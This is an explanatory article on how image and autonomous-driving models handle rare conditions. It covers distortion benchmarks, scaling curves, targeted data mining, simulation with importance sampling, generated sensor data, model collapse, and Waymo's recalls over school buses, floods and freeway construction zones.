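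For several years, researchers used ImageNet-C to measure how well image models coped with unfamiliar conditions. It adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs, which made them unfamiliar to models trained only on clean photographs. Models trained on web data now do much better on the test, but they may have seen similar images in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a dataset of 400 million web images and easily found examples of each kind of corruption. The same doubt applies to CLIP's good results on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles, because people post photographs taken from all sorts of angles.

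Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should be almost absent from the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with patches cut from other images. The remaining three add digital glitches, geometric shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion has five strengths. The task is to assign the main object to one of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair.

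A large model pretrained on 2 billion web images classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 88.2% with the checkerboard, 51.2% with the vertical lines and 24.6% with the patches. After further training on photographs with these exact distortions, its accuracy rose to 97.8%, 93.6% and 67.4%, respectively. Most of the lost accuracy was therefore due to a lack of training on these distortions, not to information missing from the images.

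Li and colleagues showed the images to 19 students for 2.5 seconds each to compare people with the models. The best of 58 models was far more accurate than the best student on the patches, the shapes and the checkerboard. The two were about equal on the other three distortions, though people did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Earlier studies had found that people did much better than models on tests of this kind.

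The models and the students often failed on different images. Their agreement on mistakes ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (no more than chance would predict) to 1 (exactly the same mistakes). How hard people find an image is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a model will miss it. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use background pixels, among other cues.

These results count against the view that image models fail whenever the input looks new. But the test only changed the appearance of familiar objects, so it can't show whether a model would recognise a vehicle it had never encountered. It is also hard to prove that the distortions are new to the models. Part of the evidence is that they are difficult for the models, which could have other causes. However, a separate comparison of image features also found that LAION-C is further from web images than ImageNet-C is.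 And because the 58 models differ in design as well as in training data, comparing them doesn't show how errors change with data alone.

### Driving and robots

Driving researchers have plotted their own curves, mostly for systems that plan a path. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier studies. Baniodeh and colleagues (2025), at Waymo, identified the best model size for a given amount of computation, and found closer agreement between scores on recorded drives and scores in simulation. Naumann and colleagues (2025) studied larger models and additional cameras. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones, so the mix of data matters as well as the total.

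Jeon and colleagues trained a model to copy human drivers, using up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo. The model received a map and the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, so its mistakes were in prediction and planning rather than perception. In simulation, collisions and departures from the road fell as the number of training scenes grew, following a curved power law that levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. These results are averages over mostly ordinary driving, and they exclude scenes with traffic lights or overpasses because of the simulator's limits.

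They then used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal numbers, to predict where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. As the training data grew, the probe became much better at this for vehicles travelling straight, but improved much less for those turning or reversing. Most recorded driving is straight, so this result is a better indication than the average curve of what happens in less common cases. With more data, the model also learned to disregard distant vehicles, but it still didn't clearly separate nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

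In simulated collisions, information about the vehicle the car was going to hit became prominent only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model registers critical vehicles too late. However, the analysis covered only collisions, so it can't show how often the model registered a dangerous vehicle in time. A second model, trained by trial and error in the simulator on up to 10,000 scenes, crashed much less often but showed a similar delay when it did.

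More data can mean more examples of the same situations or a greater variety of them. In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately for robot arms that learn partly from videos of people working with their hands. In one series, they kept the 500 most common tasks and increased the video from 1,000 to 4,000 hours. In the other, they added rarer tasks, raising the total from 500 to 6,000, and kept the average time per task about the same, so the video grew from 1,000 to 12,000 hours.

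Four times as much video of the same tasks raised scores on a standard set of robot tests from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 100 for generalisation and from 12.0 to 16.2 for long tasks. Adding the rarer tasks raised these scores to 7.0 and 16.2, but took three times as much video as the first series, and the score for precise movements fell. With equal amounts of video, the common tasks alone gave better results on several measures. Sun and colleagues recommend covering common behaviour thoroughly before adding many rare tasks.

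The reason for the drop in precision is uncertain. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so with 6,000 tasks instead of 500, each of the original tasks received about a twelfth as much training. The rare tasks may have lowered precision only by taking up training time, and longer training might have restored it. The test tasks weren't chosen for rarity, so the study measures how rare training examples affect general ability but doesn't show whether the robots became better at the rare tasks themselves.

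### Why a fitted curve can mislead

Measuring how errors on a rare condition change as training data grows requires a test set with many examples of that condition, and very few such sets exist. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* counts 647 papers since 2012 that introduced real-world driving datasets. Many datasets that cover rare scenarios are orders of magnitude smaller than the main benchmarks. In the SearchAD collection of rare road objects, some classes appear in fewer than 50 images. Even if a model were tested on 50 images and missed nothing, its true failure rate could be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level.

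Tests of medical models can also include too few rare cases to measure error rates precisely. If a hospital has 20 slides of a rare cancer and a model identifies 18 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. A second model trained on ten times as many slides might identify 19, which would halve the measured error rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A curve plotted from several results this uncertain can rise, fall or stay flat.

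Overlap between training and test data can also make a curve look better than it should. As a web dataset grows, it is more likely to contain near-copies of the test images, so some of the improvement may come from having seen almost the same picture. This matters most for rare cases, where one similar training image can decide the result, as Feldman and Zhang found. Wang and colleagues removed images that duplicated those in more than 90 common tests, but a different photograph of the same unusual object would remain. When Udandarao and colleagues removed the most similar images as well, accuracy dropped substantially, although it was still linked to frequency.

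Counts of what the training data contain are also unreliable. Udandarao and colleagues automatically searched images and their captions for concepts, and found that between 5% and 36% of images, depending on the dataset, had no concept in common with their captions. A study that counts only words in captions will therefore miss many objects in the training images, and one that relies on an automatic image tagger will include the tagger's mistakes on rare things.

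Extrapolation is the largest risk. Imagine two error curves that both start at 10% with a million images. The first is a pure power law with an exponent of 0.2. The second falls faster at first but has a floor of 2% that no amount of data can remove:

error₁ = 10% × (n / 1,000,000)^(−0.2)

error₂ = 2% + 8% × (n / 1,000,000)^(−0.303)

With 10 million training images, the first curve gives an error of 6.3% and the second 6.0%. With 100 million, both give 4.0%. A test of 1,000 images has a typical chance error of about 0.75 percentage points when the error rate is near 6%, so it couldn't distinguish the curves anywhere between 10 million and 100 million training images. With 100 billion, the first curve gives 1.0% and the second 2.2%. Only the first would eventually reach 0.1%.

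Wang and colleagues fitted a curve for each dataset to estimate its floor, the level where the error would settle if training on that dataset continued indefinitely. On ImageNet, the estimated floor was 26.7% for the dataset of 1 billion images, 24.5% for 10 billion and 23.3% for 100 billion. The model trained on 10 billion images had an error of 25.6%, already below the 26.7% floor estimated for 1 billion. Error that has levelled off can therefore start falling again when new data is added, so a plateau such as the one at 20,000 driving scenes doesn't prove that data has stopped helping.

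## Collecting, simulating and generating rare data on purpose

Many of these error curves come from adding data without regard to what the model gets wrong. Developers can instead look for the conditions missing from their data, which takes much less data than trying to capture them by random sampling.

### What a filter saves

Suppose one image in a million shows a person on crutches, and developers want 100 such images. If they pick images at random, they have to label about 100 million. If a filter first selects a subset in which one image in a thousand shows crutches, they have to label only about 100,000. At a minute per image, labeling then takes about 1,700 hours instead of 1.7 million.

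The filter doesn't need to be precise. If it catches a fraction r of the images with crutches and wrongly lets through a fraction f of all the others, the share of its output that shows crutches is

share = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If the condition appears in one in a million images (p) and the filter catches 80% of those (r), then one in a thousand selected images shows the condition when the false-positive rate (f) is about 0.08%. The other 999 are mistakes, but the filter still cuts the labelling needed to find each rare example by a factor of a thousand. Training on the selected images also gives the rare condition a larger share of each update, which helps with the signal-to-noise problem.

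The fleet still has to drive just as much, because someone on crutches has to pass a camera to be recorded. The filter also misses a fifth of the images that show one, so the fleet has to record about 125 million images to supply 100 examples. A carmaker with millions of connected vehicles can do that, but a hospital can't scan more patients than it has.

The missing fifth is also unlikely to be random, because the filter, like Waymo's automated search for rare scenes, tends to miss what existing models fail to recognise. If it never recognises crutches under a long coat, the selected images will include no examples, however many the fleet records, and a sampling gap becomes an exclusion gap. Signals that don't depend on the camera model help, such as a human driver braking hard when the model has detected nothing, or a radar echo with no matching object in the image.

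### Mining recorded data

Engineers call this kind of search data mining, and usually run it as a loop:

1. A trigger, such as hard braking or a wrong prediction, marks a possible failure.
2. A search retrieves similar scenes from the recordings.
3. Annotators or automatic tools label them.
4. Developers retrain the model on a mix of new and old data.
5. They test it again, both on fresh examples of the failure and on ordinary driving.

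Mobileye's in-house tool Meteor automates much of this. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, it processes millions of hours of recorded driving. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, writes a description of about 120 words for each clip, scores the clip for qualities such as rarity and visibility, and tags the weather and road layout. Meteor also stores embeddings of whole clips, single frames and individual objects. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are close together when the things they represent are similar. An automated agent can then search by text, similarity or score.

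The agent starts from the current model's failures on its training data and proposes a cause for each. In one example, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs before it gives enough weight to a person. The agent searches for examples such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", then runs the model on the results. If the loss on these examples is significantly worse than average, the agent accepts the explanation and passes the examples on for training. A failure caused by a single odd frame shouldn't recur in the search results. When the recordings contain too few examples, a generative model makes more, and can recreate a scene at night, in rain or in snow.

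Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write their worst-scenario objective as a game between the learner and the agent:

minimise over θ the maximum over s of E[loss(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

f_θ is the model with parameters θ, s is a scenario that the agent can describe in words, and G(s) is a source of variations on s. The agent chooses s to raise the average loss, and training changes θ to lower it.

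This is the company's own account, and it gives no measured results, such as error rates before and after using Meteor. The test for accepting an explanation also looks lenient. Partly hidden people are harder than average for almost any model, so a high loss on them doesn't confirm the proposed cause. Comparing equally hidden people who differ in the suspected feature would be more convincing.

The objective also covers only scenarios that the agent can name, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error in the same terms. They conclude that the long tail is "enumerable" with the right tools, but their definition excludes failures that the agent can't name. Koopman's slippery dry road could be such a failure, since an image of it may look the same as an image of any other dry road.

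Like resampling, retraining on dangerous scenes can make a car brake unnecessarily. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a loop in which a driving model's failures determine which kinds of scene are generated next. The training data also include paired control scenes, where the car has no reason to brake. When the researchers removed these, the rate of unnecessary braking rose from 0.003 to 0.050, and the score for making progress in control scenes fell from 0.669 to 0.224. The score for braking response, where higher is better, also fell, from 0.165 to 0.035, so the extra braking doesn't seem to have come with better reactions to danger.

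Some useful recordings already exist but few people use them. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* surveyed driving datasets from nearly 50 countries and counted their citations. Research concentrates on three of them, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which cover only a few cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Hundreds of others have few citations or none. The paper attributes this to practical obstacles: researchers can't search across datasets for a condition such as night-time snow, download links stop working, and every dataset has its own file format and labelling rules.

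To show that the neglected data are worth using, the paper tested SAM 3, a recent general-purpose model for outlining objects, on some of these datasets. The model missed regional types of emergency vehicle and had trouble with road surfaces in bad weather. These are selected examples, so they don't give a failure rate. Citations are also a rough measure of use, and they capture little of what companies do with the data privately.

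### Making rare events common in a simulator

A simulator can produce events that a fleet has never encountered or that would be too dangerous to stage. But a car tested only in dangerous traffic will crash far more often than it would on real roads, so its raw crash rate is a poor estimate of its real-world rate. Importance sampling corrects for this bias.

Let P(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x in ordinary driving and q(x) its probability in the simulator. I(x) is 1 if the car crashes in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate in ordinary driving is then

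Σ P(x) × I(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × I(x)

The right-hand side is an average over simulated situations in which each crash counts as P(x)/q(x) of a crash. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in a million, and the car under test crashes in 5% of these cases. Ordinary simulated traffic would then produce an average of one such crash in 20 million trips. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen on one trip in ten, 10,000 trips should produce about 1,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00001 / 10,000, or one in 20 million, the same as in ordinary simulated traffic.

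Choosing q is the hard part. If the simulator rarely produces a situation that causes crashes in ordinary traffic, most test runs will miss it, and a run that includes it will give it a very large weight. If q is zero for that situation, the estimate leaves it out.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability that a simulated vehicle near the test car makes a hostile manoeuvre. These manoeuvres occur only at selected moments, and the simulated vehicles mostly behave like vehicles in recorded traffic. The network learns by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a reward, which here favours precise estimates of the crash rate rather than as many crashes as possible.

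In line with the curse-of-rarity argument, Feng and colleagues deleted the uneventful moments from the network's training data and joined the rest together. In a simpler task, where the network only had to make the car crash, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned the task, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed about once in every 6 million drives of 400 metres in ordinary traffic and once in every 300 in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests, both overall and for each type of crash. Using the hostile traffic reduced the average number of tests needed to reach a fixed level of precision from 190 million to 91,000, a factor of about 2,100. The reduction was similar in a simulation of a busy German roundabout.

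Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among simulated vehicles. Because the other vehicles were simulated, the experiment tested how the car responded to traffic but not whether its sensors could detect other vehicles.

A high crash count does not show that such a test is working. In one variant, the network gathered training data using its own latest behaviour and caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting testing environment underestimated the true crash rate.

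The weights also correct only for the difference between the hostile traffic and the model of ordinary traffic, so if that model is wrong, the estimate is wrong too. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, also from 2023, describes a traffic model that passed a check against real crash data at one roundabout. The model produced one crash per 8,000 km, compared with one per 8,300 km in reality, and reproduced the mix of crash types and severities in police reports from 2016 to 2020. The check was possible because the roundabout had a record of real crashes, and most rare conditions have no such record.

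Hostile traffic can also cause crashes that no driver could avoid. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which tests the planning software of a self-driving truck, doesn't count a collision as a planner failure if avoiding it would have required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, because the truck could not have stopped in time. Of 300 simulated runs from one search method, nine ended in collisions and another ten were near misses. The failures from a second method fell into three groups, which suggests that a long list of failures may have only a few causes.

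Whether a hostile scene is solvable also matters in training. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compares simulated driving models trained on different kinds of traffic. The crash rate was 18.7% after training on replayed recordings, 16.0% with hostile traffic, and 14.8% when the hostile scenes were limited to solvable ones. It fell to 11.8% when, in addition, the training program chose scenes by how much the model could still learn from them. The results varied by one to three percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

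### Near misses

Developers can also use near misses to find failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for moments when a vehicle or pedestrian is about to cross the car's path, then varies the scene slightly to see whether the car fails. In 34,416 simulations with more than 609 failures, this method exposed up to 6.7% more failures. Starting the same search from randomly chosen moments exposed less than half as many extra failures.

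Feng and colleagues left training on near misses to later work. A 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, announced in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, took this up. In the university's simulated tests, near misses happen a thousand times as often as crashes, so they provide far more examples. The car can also learn from a near miss how to escape, while it can learn from a crash only what to avoid. Training on both was more effective than training on crashes alone.

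The announcement reports a 90% improvement in the vehicle's "safety performance" at Mcity, the university's test facility. It doesn't define safety performance or give a crash rate, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean 90% fewer crashes. The test also didn't take place on public roads.

In the same announcement, Henry Liu, who directs Mcity and co-wrote the paper on the curse of rarity, describes a "seesaw problem" that affects all these methods. After developers find a failure and train on variations of it, another side of the same problem, or a new problem, later appears. They would miss this if they retested only the failure they meant to fix.

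### Generating camera and lidar data

A traffic simulator can represent a lorry as a moving rectangle, but a perception model needs to see one. A driving world model generates the sensor data itself. *M4World* gives a detailed account of how such a model works:

1. An encoder compresses a real driving video into a smaller array of numbers, x₀.
2. The training program mixes it with random noise ε to get x_t = (1 − t) × ε + t × x₀, where t is a random number between 0 and 1.
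3. A network receives the mixture and a description of the scene, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the video, x₀ − ε.
4. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until t reaches 1. A decoder then turns the result into images.

The description includes the weather, a map, the car's path and a three-dimensional box for every object. Each box has a category and can come with a picture and a text description. The model also generates scans from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, by treating each scan as an image whose pixels represent distances. Meituan and academic researchers built the model by training a general video generator on about 40,000 ten-second driving clips.

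Developers decide where each object goes, so the generated data are already labelled. Some of these labels will be wrong, however, because the generator does not always follow its instructions. An automated judge found an object of the right category in 90.6% of the generated boxes it checked, compared with 95.4% in real videos. The object matched its text description in 59.1% of cases, compared with 75.4% in real videos.

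*M4World* tested the method on lorries carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. The developers had found fewer than five clips of such lorries in hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. They adapted the generator using these clips, mixed equally with ordinary driving, and used it to make 500 synthetic clips.

| Training data for the detector | Tree-carrying lorries found | Average precision on regular objects |
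|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real clips and 500 synthetic clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The test contained 99 marked boxes, so the detector went from finding one to finding 69, with no loss on regular objects. That is a large gain for a condition that random collection would hardly ever capture, but with so few clips on record, the 99 boxes may well show the same few lorries repeatedly. *M4World* also doesn't specify whether the clips used to tune the generator were kept out of the test. If they weren't, the synthetic clips could have reproduced the test vehicles. The paper doesn't compare adding synthetic clips with repeating the real ones many times during training, so the share of the gain that came from generation is unknown.

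*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates only part of the scene. Dashcams record many rare events, but usually with a single forward-facing camera, and the driving model in this study also needs views to the left and right. The system estimates the car's path from the front video and generates the missing side views. This could make some neglected recordings usable, because the footage of the rare event in front of the car is still real.

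They used the result to train Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a path from camera images, and tested it on rare events in a simulator. In the scores below, higher is better.

| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips and rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.0% |
| Random clips and rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0.0% |

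Random clips alone account for about 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise. The rare events with generated views added 0.032, two thirds of what the same events added with real views. The drop in collision rate from 11.1% to zero may represent only two collisions, because rates such as 5.6% and 11.1% match one and two in 18.

Adding rare events from Waymo's dataset left the average score at 0.748 and raised the collision rate to 5.6%. Scores improved for cyclists, work zones and uncommon vehicles but fell for complex intersections, because Waymo's footage contained too few scenes with people directing traffic or lanes marked by cones. Liu and colleagues conclude that matching the target condition matters more than enlarging the dataset.

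Waymo (2026) describes its own world model on its website and shows simulated drives past a tornado, across a snow-covered Golden Gate Bridge and through a flooded street with floating furniture. The model produces camera and lidar data. These examples can't show whether a car that practises on such scenes drives more safely.

### Where the generator's knowledge comes from

A generator also learns from a finite sample. If it trains on the same recordings as the perception model, it can recombine what they contain, but it adds no new evidence about the world. According to The Decoder, Waymo says its world model can simulate things its fleet has never encountered, such as an elephant on the road, because it builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that had already learned from a huge and varied collection of videos.

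This is a good answer for appearance, because people have filmed elephants even if no Waymo car has. It is less complete for lidar, because the web has few lidar scans and Waymo had to train the model further to produce them. The model's lidar scan of an elephant is therefore an extrapolation, though perhaps a safe one, since lidar depends mostly on shape. Developers also can't use a generator to find out how often elephants appear on roads. Broad pretraining isn't always enough either, since *M4World* also began with a general video model and still needed real clips of the lorries to depict them reliably.

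A related objection is that someone has to think of a scenario before asking for it. Simulated traffic partly avoids this problem, because dangerous situations can arise without anyone scripting them. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), a driving system completed about 3,500 runs on a simulated Mcity course, in traffic that responded to it. According to the paper, this continuous traffic uncovered unsafe events that nobody had known about. Meteor also partly avoids the problem, by starting from observed failures instead of a list written in advance. Both can still find only what their material allows, so a simulator that contains only cars will never produce a person crawling across the road.

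### Differences between simulated and real sensors

A model trained on simulated images may learn features that real cameras don't produce, such as edges that are slightly too sharp. Simulations can also leave out much of what happens in real driving. *A Curriculum Approach to Reduce the Dynamics-Related Reality Gap* describes a method that trains in a simple simulator, then a realistic one, and then on a real car with simulated traffic. The method accounts for how the vehicle steers and accelerates, but it doesn't model sensor noise, uncertain perception or complex interactions with human drivers. The only test on the real car was a controlled merge.

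Mixing real and generated data, as *M4World* and *OpenLongTail* both do, reduces the problem. Generated images can also be useful without being accurate. On scenes it had not trained on, *OpenLongTail* produced left and right views that typically differed from the real ones by 22% to 24% of the full brightness range, which makes them closer to plausible inventions than to reconstructions. They still provided most of the benefit of real views.

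A generated view could be harmful if it omits the reason for the driver's behaviour. For example, if a driver slowed down for a cyclist on the left and the generator fills that side with an empty pavement, the model learns to brake for no reason.

### Real images as the alternative

Before generating images of a rare condition, developers can search for real ones, including in the web collection used to train the generator. Retrieved photographs have none of the generator's mistakes, so synthetic images should have to outperform them, not just improve on having no extra images. In *OpenLongTail*, real side views did slightly better than generated ones.

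Generating data works better than searching for it when a search finds almost nothing, as happened with the tree-carrying lorries. Generation can also vary one thing at a time, for example by showing the same lorry in daylight and at night, which is rarely possible with a search. Meteor searches first and generates only what is missing.

### Repeated training on generated data

If developers train a generator on real images and then train each new generator on the previous one's output, rare conditions gradually disappear from the output. Researchers call this model collapse. It happens even if every generator exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data.

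Suppose one image in a sample of a million shows a person on crutches. A generator trained on that sample produces a million new images, each with a one-in-a-million chance of showing crutches, so there is a 37% chance that none does. In that case, the next generator, trained only on those images, has no example to learn from, and crutches can't reappear. The chance that crutches have disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A condition that starts with 100 examples has almost no chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Generators that blur or simplify unusual features would lose them sooner.

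An overall measure of variety would not reveal the loss. Under the same assumptions, the chance that two random images show different conditions falls by only one part in a million per round, so halving it would take nearly 700,000 rounds.

The remedy is to keep the original images and add generated ones in each round. Every later generator can then still train on the real photograph of crutches, although it makes up a shrinking share of the data unless developers give it extra weight. *M4World* used a single round of generation and 100 real clips for every synthetic one, so this kind of collapse is not a concern there. Developers who pretrain on web video have less control, because the web now contains many generated clips that are not marked as generated.

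## Finding and fixing failures in a driverless fleet

Once a driverless fleet is on public roads, its developers learn from its failures what they missed. They can run the cars until something goes wrong, find the cause, fix it and resume. How much this loop achieves depends on how many kinds of failure there are and whether the fixes work.

### The heavy-tail ceiling

Koopman called this loop "drive/fail/fix" in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He warned that the loop alone may never make a vehicle acceptably safe if surprises on the road have a heavy tail. A calculation with round numbers shows why.

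Suppose a fleet has one dangerous surprise per million miles, and the developers fix every kind of surprise the fleet meets. If there are ten equally common kinds, each occurs about once in 10 million miles. In 100 million miles the fleet meets each kind about ten times, and the chance of missing any particular one is e^(−10), or about 0.005%, so almost no surprises remain after the fixes.

Now suppose 100,000 equally rare kinds cause the surprises, so each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The fleet still has about 100 surprises in 100 million miles, but nearly all are of different kinds. Fixing those 100 kinds lowers the rate by 0.1%, to 0.999 surprises per million miles. Halving the rate would take about 69 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, roughly the recent pace of Waymo's fleet, that is more than 300 years.

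Developers can tell which situation they are in by checking how often kinds of surprise repeat. The total number of surprises is about 100 in both, but the Good-Turing estimate, here the share of surprises whose kind has come up only once, is close to zero with ten kinds and close to 100% with 100,000.

Real surprises aren't all equally rare, so developers would encounter the most common ones first, and the rate of surprises would fall quickly and then more slowly. A fix may also cover kinds of surprise the fleet has never met. Koopman expects this to help somewhat if developers use the surprises they have seen to identify whole classes of unusual situations. If each fix in the second example covered 100 kinds instead of one, fixing the same 100 surprises would remove almost 10% of the problem.

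The calculation also assumes that every fix works. If half of them fail, even the fleet with only ten kinds still has about half its surprises. This matters for Waymo because some of its best-known failures in 2025 and 2026 happened again after a fix.

### School buses

When Waymo decides that a software fault is a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars and can send them new software, so a recall doesn't necessarily take them off the road.

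Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do next. After this change, the software could wrongly calculate that a waiting Waymo car was blocking the bus, and move the car on.

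The affected cars were already stopping, so they had presumably detected the bus. School buses also aren't rare. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the fleet handles "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Even 2,000 a week would come to 32,000 in a 16-week term, although some of those buses may not have been stopping. A shortage of bus images is therefore an unlikely cause, but the new prediction method may have learned from too few recordings of cars waiting at a stop arm.

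Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in these incidents, and by 17 November they had updated all 3,067 cars. The recall report of 10 December links 12 citations but no collisions to the fault.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had a longer list, with 19 violations reported in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates, but they are weak evidence against the fix because Waymo began installing it only that day. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the count had reached 24 by mid-January. Waymo had tested its software on school buses at the district in December. Such a session lets engineers record the lights and stop arm from whatever angles they need, but it didn't end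 the violations.

One of the later violations, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In clear daylight, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

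Missing data might explain why the software requested help, but it doesn't explain why the answer was wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers were making the same mistake.

Another incident shows that an early explanation can be incomplete. CBS News' *Federal agency investigating how Waymos handle stopped school buses after viral incident* reported that, after a Waymo car drove around a school bus in Atlanta in September 2025, the company said the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. Transport Topics dates this incident to 22 September, and the recall report gives the same date for the first event caused by the prediction fault. If they are the same event, the blocked view was at most part of the cause.

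In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, a period that includes the summer holidays.

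The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the fleet then drove for almost a year, so the update may still have helped even though most of the violations came after it. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported Waymo's claim that its updated software does better than human drivers around school buses. Checking that claim would require the number of violations per stopped bus for both the cars and human drivers.

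### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed and kept going. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that floodwater washed the car off the road in San Antonio.

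Koopman had used a flooded road as an example of a condition far outside the training data, where the software would have no basis for any response. In this case the software recognised at least a possible hazard but responded wrongly. The recall report describes the same fault in 3,791 cars, which might slow down for floodwater on faster roads but not stop.

Missing data could still have contributed. The surface of a flooded road can look much the same whether the water is ankle-deep or waist-deep, so thousands of flood images would be of limited use unless the developers knew how deep the water was in each one.

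The other possibility is that the software decided poorly under uncertainty. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that the water is too deep. Stopping on a 40 mph road risks a collision from behind, while driving on risks losing the car. The better choice depends on how harmful each outcome would be, and the developers have to build that judgement into the system. More recordings would make the 30% estimate more accurate but wouldn't determine whether the car should stop.

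Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was more likely on fast roads. This reduced the cars' exposure to floods but didn't change how they responded to water. In May, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and further trouble with flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). Texas Public Radio reports that by October Waymo had said the problem was fixed and had opened its San Antonio service to all customers. The cars' behavior in the next serious flood will show whether the fix works.

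### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in which the company's cars drove into construction zones. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had added measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

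Waymo then suspended all freeway service. It began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 cars.

According to the recall report, the software could fail to recognise a construction zone, give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The failure to recognise a zone could well come from missing data, and the report mentions unrecognised closure signs in Phoenix. Construction zones are common enough that Waymo used them as a search category when it built its dataset of difficult scenes. But a closed ramp approached at freeway speed is a more specific condition, and the fleet had only a few months of passenger service on freeways in which to encounter one.

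The second cause is closer to the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software put one safety or courtesy rule ahead of another that should have come first. The update was meant to improve recognition and correct the priorities. It also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, which helps even if recognition stays imperfect.

The problem came back, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the two incidents the department cited. Three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and a car on another freeway tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back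 traffic. The department said both incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for the ones in May. Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other markets, and the California ban will last until the company demonstrates an effective remedy.

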